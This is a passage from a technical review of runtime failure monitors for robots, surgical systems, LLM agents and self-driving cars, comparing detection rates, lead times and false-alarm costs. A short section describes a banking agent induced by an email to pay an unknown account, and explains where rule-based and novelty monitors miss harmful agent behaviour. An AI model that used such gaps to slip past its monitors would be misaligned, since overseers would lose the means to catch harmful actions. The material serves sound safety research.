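Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on BotFails, a dataset of ten household and industrial tasks in which a person operated the robot. Someone walking past in the background is a harmless anomaly, and a spilled cup is a failure. They also used recordings of a robot soldering on its own, where stray screws on the work surface were harmless and dropping the iron was a failure.

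The statistical part alone separated anomalous images from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.705 on BotFails and 0.867 on soldering, compared with 0.652 and 0.826 for the density score logpZO. When Rolland and colleagues counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal soldering images that passed without an alarm dropped by 23 percentage points. With the vision-language filter, the system flagged 85.8% of the images that showed a failure and passed 74.8% of the others.

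A quarter of the harmless images triggered an alarm. That rate is per image, and a run contains many images. If the errors were independent, ten harmless images would give about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. Neighboring images look alike, so the real chance must be lower, but probably still well over 25% of harmless runs would trigger an alarm.

The filter can only dismiss alarms, so it can't catch a failure that the statistical part missed, and it sometimes dismisses a real alarm. In a soldering run that Rolland and colleagues illustrate, it removed several false alarms but also introduced "a small number of false negatives". They don't report which kinds of failure it wrongly dismissed. The complete system missed 14.2% of the failure images, some of which never reached the filter. Errors of order are a known weak point, because if a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong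 sequence, each image may match some moment of a demonstration, and then no alarm reaches the filter.

A filter like this could still help a lot. If it dismissed 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the correct ones in the 10,000-run example, about 50 false alarms and 8 correct ones would remain, and precision would rise from 1.8% to 14%. But the filter's knowledge of what is dangerous comes from the vision-language model's training and the task description. The demonstrations contain neither spilled cups nor passers-by, so the filter can't learn from them which of the two matters.

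### Familiar danger

Sometimes the traces already contain the danger. Suppose the household agent turns off the stove before leaving the kitchen in half the recorded runs and leaves it on in the other half, which the rule forbids. Now suppose the family is making a stock that must simmer all day, so the rule instead requires leaving the stove on. The runs that were safe are now unsafe, and vice versa, but the traces are the same, and so is any score calculated from them. A pure novelty score therefore can't show which half is dangerous.

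A novelty score may flag an unsafe act that is rare in the traces, but calibration limits how often it can do so. In the simulated shop, 21 of the 265 successful runs (about 8%) broke a rule. If the engineer calibrates on runs like these, a 5% alarm target allows about 13 alarms per 265 runs on average. Even if every alarm fell on a rule-breaking run, the monitor would miss about 8 of the 21.

Failure is normal for some systems. The coding agent SWE-agent failed in 84.3% of the runs that Cho and colleagues studied. They predicted failure well from features of their automata, with an AUROC of up to 0.94 on one dataset, but only after training a classifier on labeled successes and failures.

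#### Ordinary steps with a harmful result

In other cases, each step is ordinary and the harm comes from how the steps fit together. Whether a monitor can detect this depends on what the engineer puts into the trace. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a banking assistant. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account appears in the past transactions, while in the harmful run it goes to an account that appears only in an email.

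If traces record only tool names, the two runs have identical traces, so every model must give them the same score. If they also record whether the recipient appears in past transactions, "send money to an unknown account" becomes a separate step with its own count. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their rules by hand instead of learning them from traces, but their results give a rough idea of how much the extra field helps.

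| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any transfer of money | 79% | 44% |
| transfer to an unknown account | 70% | 24% |

The last column is rough because there were only 25 harmless runs. The remaining false alarms make sense, because people sometimes pay a new supplier.

A missing step can be as harmful as a wrong one. Deleting a file is normal after the user has approved it, but a model whose state holds only the last activity has no record of an approval given five steps earlier. Adding "approved" to the state would solve this, but the engineer has to know beforehand that approvals matter. Harm spread over several steps is also hard to locate in time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors that focused on the agent's actions placed their first flag within the harmful stretch in only 33–50% of such traces.

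#### Harmful content in a normal sequence

Kekatos and colleagues ran their general rules on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labeled safe or unsafe. The rules fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely separated the two. Most of the harm was in the content, such as leaked private information, false statements and dangerous advice. For example, an agent that emails a customer's medical history to a stranger makes the same tool call as one that emails a meeting time.

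Adding the text to the trace is necessary here, but it may not be enough. Nearly every message has new wording, so a monitor has to score messages by similarity, and harmful text can be very similar to harmless text. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far the text of customer-service runs was from the text of successful runs. This distance predicted failure hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.55). In most of the failures, the agent stopped too early and closed with a fluent reply. Only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that made the goal unreachable.

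### What should an alarm trigger?

If the monitor in the 10,000-run example stops the system at every alarm, it prevents at most 9 harmful outcomes and interrupts about 500 harmless runs. This is worthwhile only if one harmful outcome costs more than about 55 needless stops. The same reasoning gives the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping still breaks even, if 0.1% of runs are dangerous and the monitor catches 90% of them:

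| Cost of one harmful outcome, in needless stops | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 90% |

An operator can accept more false alarms when responding to them does less harm. Pausing a warehouse robot for a second does almost no harm, while aborting an operation on a patient is expensive and may be dangerous. ProbGuard's household tests also showed that warning the agent reduced the number of completed runs far less than stopping it did.

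An operator can therefore use more than one threshold. With 99 calibration runs, the system could slow down above the 90th peak, which at most 10% of familiar runs should exceed, and stop above the 99th, which at most 1% should exceed. Slowing to half speed would give the corridor robot four seconds instead of two between the alarm in cell 5 and the unseen region. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest grading the response by kind of failure. Their monitor lists the three most likely kinds, and the operator can respond to the riskiest with a stop, a retry or a handover to a person. This requires labeled examples of failures, because a novelty score indicates only how unusual a situation is.

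Asking a person to review each alarm lets the system keep running when the alarm is false, but at three minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 25 hours on the 509 alarms to find nine dangerous runs. The reviewer might well start to dismiss alarms without reading them. Kekatos and colleagues consider their general rules, which fired on 29.3% of harmless runs, suitable for sorting runs for human review but not for blocking actions. When these rules fired before the final harmful call, the median lead was one tool call, so the agent would have to wait for the reviewer's decision.

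Stopping isn't always safe either. If an alarm halts the household agent on the porch, the stove stays on. Sending the agent back to the kitchen would be better, but an engineer can program that response only for a danger someone has already thought of.

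## What have experiments with robots shown?

Monitors can be compared fairly only on the same runs, because some failures are much easier to detect than others. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues compared nine scores on the same 400 runs of surgical robots. Their results show how well monitors recognize a failure that has already begun. Fewer experiments have measured whether an alarm came early enough to prevent a failure.

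### Twenty ways for a surgical robot to fail

The experiments used a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. In simulation, the robot picked up a needle and placed a ring over a post. The physical robot pulled back synthetic tissue and inserted a shunt (a small tube). A control network called ACT, which had learned each task from one operator's demonstrations, planned several actions at a time in groups called *action chunks*.

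The world model takes four compressed camera images and the next four commands. It learns from the demonstrations what the image at the end of those commands should look like. Training produces a function $F$ that gradually turns random noise into such an image. To score a new image $x_1$, the monitor runs this process backward:

$$\frac{dx_s}{ds} = F(x_s, s, c), \qquad r = \|x_0\|^2$$

Here $s$ runs from 1 down to 0, $c$ contains the earlier images and the commands, and $x_0$ is the noise that would have produced the image. This noise is ordinary if the image fits the history and the commands, but its squared length $r$ is unusually large if the image is unexpected. The score resembles the density score logpZO, except that it depends on what came before. Like surprise, it can't be computed without the actual outcome.

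The test set contained 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. In 90 of the failures, the control network dropped the needle, gripped badly or missed its target without any interference. Huang and colleagues caused the other 230, for example by making an object slip, holding the tissue in place, or covering the camera image with blood or freezing the image. The table gives results for the wrist camera, except for the two scores based on planned actions, which used both cameras.

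| Score | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-matching world model | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| The same, without the commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Density (logpZO) | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Random network distillation (RND) | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement between three control networks | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Entropy of the planned actions | 29.4% | 0% |
| Distance from the world model's prediction | 19.7% | 7.5% |
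| Vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% |
| Uncertainty of the world model's predictions | 4.1% | 0% |

Three of these scores come from the same trained world model, and they caught 95.6%, 19.7% and 4.1% of failures. Of the three, only the score that caught 4.1% is one a monitor could calculate before seeing the outcome. Camera placement also mattered a great deal, since the score that did best with the wrist camera caught only 46.2% of failures with the fixed camera.

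The world model detected 98.7% of the induced failures and 87.8% of those that arose without interference. The next table shows selected failure types, again from the wrist camera. The delay is the average time from the start of the failure to the world model's alarm.

| Failure | Setting | World model | logpZO | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper loses the tissue | physical | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0.07 s |
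| Ring drops | simulated | 19/20 | 14/20 | 0.32 s |
| Tissue is held in place | physical | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0.34 s |
| Needle slips | simulated | 20/20 | 4/20 | 0.44 s |
| Ring drifts sideways | simulated | 20/20 | 0/20 | 0.41 s |
| Shunt drifts sideways | physical | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0.25 s |
| Robot moves differently than commanded | simulated | 20/20 | 6/20 | 1.06 s |
| Needle is gripped insecurely | simulated | 18/20 | 5/20 | 1.77 s |
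| Shunt misses the opening | physical | 8/10 | 10/10 | 1.58 s |
| Ring misses the post | simulated | 13/20 | 13/20 | 2.33 s |
| Needle starts in an unusual place | simulated | 20/20 | 20/20 | 3.44 s |
| Camera freezes | physical | 9/10 | 1/10 | 1.70 s |

#### Why these rates don't measure advance warning

Huang and colleagues count a failure as detected only if the monitor's score exceeds its threshold at or after the annotated onset. If a monitor raised an alarm two seconds before a needle dropped, but its score was back to normal by the time of the drop and stayed there, the run would count as a miss. They report alarms before the onset separately and measure delay from the onset, so a delay can never be negative.

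An alarm that comes after an error begins may still come before the harm. If a robot grips a needle insecurely and drops it four seconds later, an alarm 1.77 seconds after the grip leaves more than two seconds to put the needle down safely. The study doesn't report how long such errors took to have consequences.

The tests also favored novelty detectors because all 80 successful runs took place under ordinary conditions. None contained harmless novelty, such as a little blood on the lens that didn't affect the task or an extra needle lying safely to one side, so the 2.5% false-alarm rate doesn't include false alarms from such cases.

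#### Simulation and hardware

The world model caught 230 of 240 simulated failures (96%) and 76 of 80 physical ones (95%). The density score caught 128 of the simulated failures (53%) and 70 of the physical ones (88%). The world model's lead on the physical robot came from the ten runs with a frozen camera. Without those runs, the density score caught 69 of 70 failures and the world model caught 67. Huang and colleagues note that a simple dedicated check may be enough to detect a frozen camera.

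The physical tasks and failures differed from the simulated ones, so the hardware itself may not explain the change. For example, losing hold of the tissue alters the wrist image more obviously than a small slip does. But the world model clearly would have helped less on the physical tasks than it did in simulation.

The average delay was about 0.86 seconds on the physical robot and 1.01 seconds in simulation. The simulations ran at about a fifth of normal speed and the delays are in wall-clock time, so the 0.44-second delay for a slipping needle covers only two or three camera images.

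### Signs of trouble in the robot's plans

When a robot has no reliable way to continue, its successive plans may contradict each other before anything goes visibly wrong. Sentinel, a monitor from 2024, combined STAC's check for contradictory plans with a vision-language model that judged whether the task was still progressing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes this work as detecting impending failures without failure data. *Rewind-IL* (2026) also compares the overlapping parts of successive plans. When they differ too much, it returns the robot to an earlier state that it has verified as safe.

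FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combines the plans with a novelty score. At each step, it samples $B$ possible action chunks from the control network and adds up the entropy at each of the $H$ planned steps:

$$s_t = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat{E}\big(a^{(1)}_{t+i}, \ldots, a^{(B)}_{t+i}\big)$$

Here $a^{(j)}_{t+i}$ is plan $j$'s action for step $t+i$, and $\hat{E}$ estimates the entropy by sorting the actions into bins. Entropy is more useful than variance because a robot often has several good options. When four of eight plans go left around an obstacle and four go right, the variance is high, but the entropy is only one bit. If all eight plans fall into different bins, the entropy is three bits, and the robot probably has no clear plan.

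FIPER raises an alarm only if, over a window of recent steps, the plans are scattered and the observations are also unfamiliar, as measured by an RND score. Römer and colleagues trained and calibrated it only on successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each physical one. The test conditions were partly new, with blocks of different sizes, moved targets, a twisted rope and unfamiliar starting positions for a chair.

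FIPER, which requires both signs before it raises an alarm, caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. When either sign was enough, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs. Requiring both signs removed many alarms about harmless novelty, much as the vision-language filter of Rolland and colleagues does. On the physical robots, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.85 for folding the rope and 0.96 for pushing the chair.

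The rope task gives some evidence that plans can reveal trouble earlier than the RND score does. Used alone, the entropy of the plans triggered alarms after 13% of the maximum run length on average, compared with 44% for the RND score. However, Römer and colleagues measured both times from the start of the run, so they don't show how long before the failure the alarms came. A monitor also can't sample alternative plans from ordinary traces, which contain only the actions the robot took.

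### Failures in tasks the monitor has never seen

A monitor trained on failures in some tasks may recognize failures in others. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) tested this with vision-language-action models, which are large control networks that follow written instructions. Their monitor uses the network's internal features and learns from labeled successes and failures. They held out from training 3 of 10 tasks in one simulated benchmark, 1 of 4 tasks for each robot in another, and 3 of 13 tasks on a physical arm.

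On the held-out simulated tasks, the better version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC of the density score logpZO fell from 0.80 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new ones, even though Gu and colleagues had adapted it to learn from failures as well. The comparison is a reasonable test of novelty because whole tasks were missing from the training data. But one version of SAFE adds a positive number to its score at every step, so the score partly reflects how many steps have passed. Another version without this running total did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.77.

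Gu and colleagues also marked the times of failures in the simulations by hand. They conclude that SAFE can raise alarms early in a run, potentially before the failure. In their examples from the physical arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

Liu and colleagues, who developed ReAP, tested several of these monitors by replaying the same runs of a physical robot. The table shows balanced accuracy, where 0.50 is chance.

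| Monitor | Learned from failures? | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC (from Sentinel) | no | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| RND | no | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| logpZO | no | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| FIPER | no | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| SAFE | yes | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| ReAP | yes | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Among the monitors that learned without failures, a different one was best for each task. FIPER did as well as ReAP with the cubes but was hardly better than chance with the cloth. An engineer who has only successful runs can't tell beforehand which monitor will suit a task. ReAP avoided this problem by learning from failures in the same three tasks, so its results are weak evidence of how it would do in new situations. The timing results are given as shares of the run length and don't show how much time was left before a failure.

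### A verdict before the gripper closes

A grasp has a natural deadline, because the robot can still stop without disturbing anything until the gripper touches the object. Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, built a monitor around this deadline for a physical two-armed robot. It works as follows:

1. The monitor searches the robot's planned actions for a command to close the gripper.
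2. Half a second before that command, it gives the current camera images and the planned actions to a world model.
3. The world model predicts a compressed image for half a second after the gripper closes.
4. A simple classifier estimates from this prediction whether the grasp will fail. If the risk is too high, the robot stops.

Zheng and colleagues checked the alarms by making the robot pause for five seconds with its gripper open and then continue with the same plan, which showed what would have happened without the monitor. They ran 50 live attempts per object. The table also gives the AUROC of FAIL-Detect, which learned only from successful attempts, at the same moment before the grasp.

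| Object | Failures predicted | Successful grasps stopped | AUROC, ContactGuard | AUROC, FAIL-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

In total, ContactGuard predicted 82 of 94 failures in advance on a physical robot and would have stopped 13 of 106 successful grasps. Half a second was enough to stop before contact, and the calculation takes about 22 milliseconds.

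The forecast used the plan for each attempt, as the successful monitor in the corridor did. When Zheng and colleagues kept the images the same but replaced a successful attempt's plan with one from a failed attempt, the predicted risk rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the object. A classifier given only the current images had a lower AUROC than the forecast for every object.

The world model learned from unlabeled traces, but the classifier needed labels. Zheng and colleagues labeled roughly 250 attempts per object as successes or failures and set some aside to choose the threshold. Without those labels, the monitor could predict how the gripper and box would look but not whether that meant a failed grasp. FAIL-Detect's novelty score was not a good substitute for labels on the box. Its AUROC of 0.28 means that it usually rated successful approaches as more unusual than failed ones.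 Zheng and colleagues don't report a novelty score for the predicted images, although a monitor could calculate one from traces and plans alone.

The 50 attempts were new runs of familiar tasks. ContactGuard therefore shows that a robot can predict a familiar kind of failure, which is easier than predicting when it will enter an unseen region.

### A dropped cable and a falling robot

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues describe a rare example of a novelty score rising before a physical failure. They trained and validated a world model on 83 ordinary runs in which a two-armed robot handled cables in a data center. The score was the model's uncertainty about the next observation, and they set its threshold on seven more ordinary runs.

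In one test run, the robot began to unplug a connected cable instead of plugging one in. The uncertainty rose rapidly while the grippers still held the cable, and shortly afterward the robot dropped it. Unplugging was probably missing from the training runs, so the monitor may have warned of the failure by detecting the unfamiliar action. The uncertainty also rose during three harmless attempts to grab a cable, because such attempts made up only a small part of the training data.

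This is one illustrated run, and Ward and colleagues didn't measure lead times. The uncertainty score caught 95.1% of failed runs and passed 87.9% of ordinary ones, averaged over different calibration splits. logpZO caught 91.3% and passed 86.8%. There were only nine failed runs and seven ordinary ones, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. A technician steered the robot remotely, so the traces record a person's decisions.

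The result seems to contradict the surgical study, where an uncertainty score caught only 4.1% of failures. Ward and colleagues' network outputs its uncertainty directly, while Huang and colleagues estimated it from the spread of 16 sampled predictions. The 4.1% may therefore reflect how Huang and colleagues adapted the score, and it doesn't prove that uncertainty is useless for early warning.

Falls are easier to time. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) predicted falls of Digit, a two-legged robot about 1.6 meters tall. They trained networks on simulated pushes, labeled by whether the robot fell. In 200 new simulations, the alarm came an average of 0.42 seconds after the push and 1.17 seconds before the fall, with no false alarms. Part of those 1.17 seconds is the fall itself, because the robot counts as fallen only when its center of mass is close to the ground.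 The alarm still came early enough that switching to a recovery controller prevented 97% of the falls.

On the physical robot, the monitor raised seven alarms and predicted an average of 1.04 seconds until a fall. Prabhakaran and colleagues couldn't measure the true lead time or tell which alarms were false, because the recovery controller took over at each alarm.

The monitor had learned only from pushes to the center of the robot's back, and it was less reliable for unfamiliar pushes. When Prabhakaran and colleagues pushed the simulated robot elsewhere, the average false-alarm rate rose from zero to 8%, and to 13% for pushes from the side. The average error in the predicted time until the fall rose from 0.01 seconds to more than 0.2, and the largest error was 2.41 seconds. Further training on pushes from other directions fixed most of these problems.

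### Sudden and gradual failures

Gradual failures should leave more time for a warning, but their first steps can look normal from outside. In the surgical study, the alarm came within half a second of a slip or a drop but took about two seconds for an insecure grip or a ring that missed the post. *AEGIS* (2026) describes the failure of a long robot task as a slow spiral, with early signs in the control network's internal activations, which an ordinary trace does not include.

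The world model flagged sideways drift of the ring and the shunt from their intended paths in less than half a second. Huang and colleagues caused this drift by adding a constant error to the robot's movements, so the images stopped matching the commands almost at once. A control network that slowly chooses worse actions would be harder to detect this way, because the robot would still move exactly as commanded.

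It is difficult to say when a failure began in a long task. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) monitored simulated household tasks that lasted more than 8,000 steps on average. Its monitor learned from world-model features and labels for whole runs, and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method. The monitor took the step number as an input, and its AUROC was calculated from the highest score in each run, so differences in run length could have improved its results. Without onset times, we can't tell whether its alarms came before or after the failures.

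A sudden cause can still allow a useful warning if the harm takes time to follow. Digit takes more than a second to fall after a brief push, whereas a needle that slips from the gripper is lost almost immediately. The time available for a warning runs from the first observable sign to the harm, and it depends on the physics of the task as much as on the monitor.

| Monitor | Learned from failures? | New test conditions? | What the timing measures |
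|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical world model | no | yes, many induced changes | delay after the failure began |
| FIPER | no | yes, changed objects and positions | time from the start of the run |
| SAFE | yes | yes, new tasks | time from the start, with marked failure times in simulation |
| ReAP | yes | no, the same physical tasks | time from the start of the run |
| ContactGuard | yes, for its classifier | no, new runs of the same tasks | fixed half second before the gripper closes |
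| Cable robot | no | yes, failures absent from training | no lead time measured |
| Foresight | yes | mostly the same tasks | no failure onset marked |
| Fall prediction | yes | yes, new push directions in simulation | time until the fall |

On physical robots, the best evidence that a monitor can warn early enough to be useful comes from poor approaches to a grasp, which ContactGuard needed labeled failures to recognize. The falling robot's monitor, which was also trained on falls, probably gave about a second of warning. Among monitors trained without failure data, the dropped cable is the clearest case of a score rising before the failure. Monitors of this kind detected slipping objects, lost tissue and obstructed movements only after they had begun.

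An obstacle in the robot's path might be easier to warn about early using ordinary traces. *PATCH* (2026) describes a monitor that watches only the part of the image that shows where the robot is about to move. It raises an alarm if it detects a lasting change there that the robot's own motion doesn't explain. Such a monitor could respond to a misplaced tool before the arm reaches it, if the tool is visible and the robot's plan is known.

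## What has been shown for self-driving vehicles?

A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 13 meters per second, so a warning three seconds before a crash leaves some room to slow down or stop. Researchers have mostly looked for such warnings in simulators, where they can control the weather. Robotaxis have also run into trouble on public roads, outside any planned experiment.

### SelfOracle: a monitor that learned from normal driving

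The founding experiment is SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana released as a preprint in 2019 and published in 2020. The monitor needs only camera images of normal driving. An autoencoder redraws each image, and the monitor measures how far the result is from the original:

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ color values in the image and $x'_i$ is the redrawn value. The autoencoder was trained only on normal driving, so this *reconstruction error* should grow when snow or darkness changes the view. The monitor compares the average of the last few errors with a threshold.

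Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. They set the threshold so that only a chosen share $\epsilon$ of the distribution lies above it. In their example, the distribution has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is then about 0.056 for $\epsilon = 5\%$ and 0.065 for $\epsilon = 1\%$. Unlike conformal calibration, this method works only if the distribution fits the errors well.

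Three driving networks each drove three tracks in the Udacity simulator under eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition was normal, four each added one change (a day/night cycle, rain, snow or fog), and three combined the day/night cycle with one kind of weather.

Stocco and Calzana cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. They counted an alarm as correct only if a further *reaction period* of 50 frames, a little over four seconds, passed before the car crashed or left the road. They did not count alarms during the reaction period because those came too late.

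| Version and setting | Misbehaviors predicted | Precision | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, DAVE-2 network, 5% | 76% | 33% | 13.4% | 4.2% |
| Variational autoencoder, all three networks, 5% | 77% | 28% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Variational autoencoder, all three networks, 1% | 56% | 32% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Prediction from earlier frames, all three networks, 5% | 10% | 32% | 0.7% | 0% |

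SelfOracle predicted 77% of misbehaviors at its 5% setting, where the false-alarm rate was 4.6%. Its headline result combines that 77% with a warning time of up to six seconds and a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but no single setting achieved all three. The six-second figure comes from a separate test with longer reaction periods, which measured the area under the precision-recall curve, not the share of misbehaviors predicted.

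The false-alarm rates are per three-second window, and an hour of driving contains about 1,200 windows. A rate of 4.6% therefore means roughly 55 false alarms per hour of normal driving. The 1% setting would reduce this to two or three per hour, but the monitor would miss 44% of the misbehaviors.

When SelfOracle monitored DAVE-2, a network that steers from single camera images, it raised alarms in 453 windows under changed conditions, and 149 of them preceded a crash or a departure from the road. The other 304 count as false alarms, although many were probably responses to real changes in the weather. SelfOracle is better at detecting unfamiliar conditions than at predicting which of them will lead to a crash or a departure from the road.

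The version in the last row predicts each frame from the frames before it, so its error is a simple form of surprise. It ranked the windows about as well as the variational autoencoder did (AUROC 0.915 against 0.924) but caught only 10% of misbehaviors. The threshold from the gamma curve was evidently too high, since a 5% setting should have produced some false alarms in normal driving but produced none. A threshold taken from held-out normal laps might have caught many more misbehaviors.

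#### Weather that worsens slowly

The rain, snow and fog varied gradually between their lightest and heaviest levels over a 60-second cycle, and daylight also faded gradually. A density-like score needs this kind of gradual approach. Stocco and Calzana were surprised that predictions hardly got worse when they lengthened the reaction period, but they warn that this may be partly because the anomalies in their tracks increased smoothly.

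SelfOracle warned after the car had entered an unseen region, but before any harm occurred. No training image contained rain, so the car entered that region with the first drops. The alarm came later, when the rain was heavy enough to push the error over the threshold.

*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Jang, 2021) added automatic responses to the same kind of monitor, so that the car slows down, brakes hard or leaves autonomous mode as the reconstruction error grows. The best version predicted between 80% and 93% of misbehaviors, depending on the driving network, and its responses prevented 89% of those it predicted. These tests used the same simulator and similar weather, so they don't show how the monitor would handle an abrupt change, such as mud covering the windshield.

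### Adding the driving network

SelfOracle has no connection to the network that steers the car. If that network is badly trained, the car can leave the road on a sunny day, in front of scenery that the autoencoder redraws perfectly well. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, therefore looked at which parts of the image influence the steering. Their *attention map* is the derivative of the steering angle with respect to each pixel:

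$$h(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $f$ is the driving network and $x$ is the image. On an ordinary road, the map highlights the lane markings. Before a failure, some of the attention moves to the background or jumps between frames. The best version of ThirdEye measured how much the map changed between frames. On average, it predicted 99% of failures one to three seconds ahead, with a precision of 44%. Calculating the derivative requires the network's weights, so nobody could build this monitor from traces alone.

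In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) instead trained an ensemble of driving networks and measured how much their steering angles differed. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its output varies. The table shows the share of failures that each monitor predicted, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

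| Monitor | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty network, sunny weather | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 89% | 92% | 78% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 samples | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% |

SelfOracle's weakness is with faulty networks. It caught 82% of these cases one second before the failure, but only 41% three seconds before. The images probably began to look unusual only once the car was drifting off course. In one failure that Stocco and colleagues illustrate, SelfOracle's error crossed the threshold only after the car had left the road.

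Grewal and colleagues trained the ensemble's networks on sunny images paired with a human driver's steering angles, and apparently scored images recorded while other networks were driving. They describe the ensemble as a white-box method, meaning one that uses the driving network's internals, but if the images were recorded that way, an engineer with camera images and steering commands could build the same monitor without the deployed network's weights. This makes the ensemble the most promising result here for a monitor that has only traces. Five networks gave most of the benefit and took 2.5 milliseconds per image.

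#### A ranking that reversed

The two older monitors ranked in opposite order in the two studies. Both studies use the $F_3$ score, which combines precision with the share of failures caught and gives more weight to the latter. ThirdEye scored 85 and SelfOracle 57 in the 2022 study, but ThirdEye scored 66 and SelfOracle 75 in the 2024 study.

Compared with the 2022 study, Grewal and colleagues gave SelfOracle a stricter threshold, matched each window's length to the real frame rate, and counted 265 failures instead of 349. Part of the 2022 gap between SelfOracle and ThirdEye may also be due to a mistake. For SelfOracle in extreme weather, Stocco and colleagues report a precision of 23%, a recall of 87% and an $F_3$ of 33, but that precision and recall give an $F_3$ of about 68. Using 68 would raise SelfOracle's average to about 69, still well below ThirdEye's but much closer.

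Grewal and colleagues also report each monitor's results at the threshold that worked best in the tests, which an engineer with only data from normal driving couldn't identify. Both studies describe their false alarms as coming from sunny laps but elsewhere report measuring precision in anomalous conditions. So it is unclear whether an alarm in harmless rain counted as false, as it did in the original SelfOracle experiment.

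### Forecasting a collision instead of scoring an image

None of these tracks had traffic like a city street, where the danger often comes from another vehicle. A car pulling out of a side street can be dangerous even when the weather is normal and every object in the image is familiar, because the danger depends on where that car and the self-driving car will be in two seconds.

*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) predicts a probability distribution for a number that measures safety and raises an alarm based on the unsafe end of that distribution. Suppose the distance to the car ahead must stay above two meters. If the forecast for two seconds from now has a median of six meters but a 5% chance of less than one, the monitor warns even though the most likely outcome is safe. The method was effective in simulations of driving and of an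 aircraft following a centerline. However, someone has to choose the safety measure and its limit, so the monitor relies on information about danger that ordinary traces don't provide.

A monitor can also measure surprise in traffic. If its model gives a waiting car a 2% chance of pulling out in the next second and the car does pull out, the surprise is about 5.6 bits. This may raise an alarm two seconds before a collision. But the surprise would be just as large if the car pulled out at a safe distance, so the monitor would still need to check whether the vehicles' paths cross.

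*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) compares a tool called Foresee with SelfOracle in CARLA, a simulator with traffic and pedestrians. After a simulation ends without a crash, Foresee uses speeds, positions, turning rates and distances from the run to find moments when another road user's path crossed the car's, or would have crossed it after a small change. It then replays the few seconds around each moment with a different vehicle or steering angle and checks whether the near miss becomes a collision.

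Across 34,416 simulations, Foresee exposed 38% more failures than the same procedure guided by SelfOracle, and 129% more than a random choice of moments. Positions and speeds seem to be better clues to a collision than the appearance of the image. However, Foresee is a testing tool that chooses moments in hindsight, based on when each vehicle came closest, so the result doesn't show how early a warning would come on a live drive.

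Work from 2026 has moved toward what a car should do after a warning. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares its own system, which can revise a recovery maneuver after feedback, with six safeguards around a fixed driving model. One safeguard slows the car when the model's scores for its candidate paths are too close together, and another lets a language model choose a recovery option when the scene looks anomalous. *AutoAgent0*'s system had the highest driving score and success rate. The safeguard that slows the car uses the model's internal scores, so it too needs more than traces. The driving score also doesn't show how early an alarm came.

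ProbGuard's driving tests measured lead time before a violation, but they relied on expert rules. For driving monitors that learned only from normal images, the evidence for early warning comes mainly from a simulated car driving alone on a closed track at 30 miles per hour.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo's driverless cars had stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. The cars appeared unable to interpret their surroundings.

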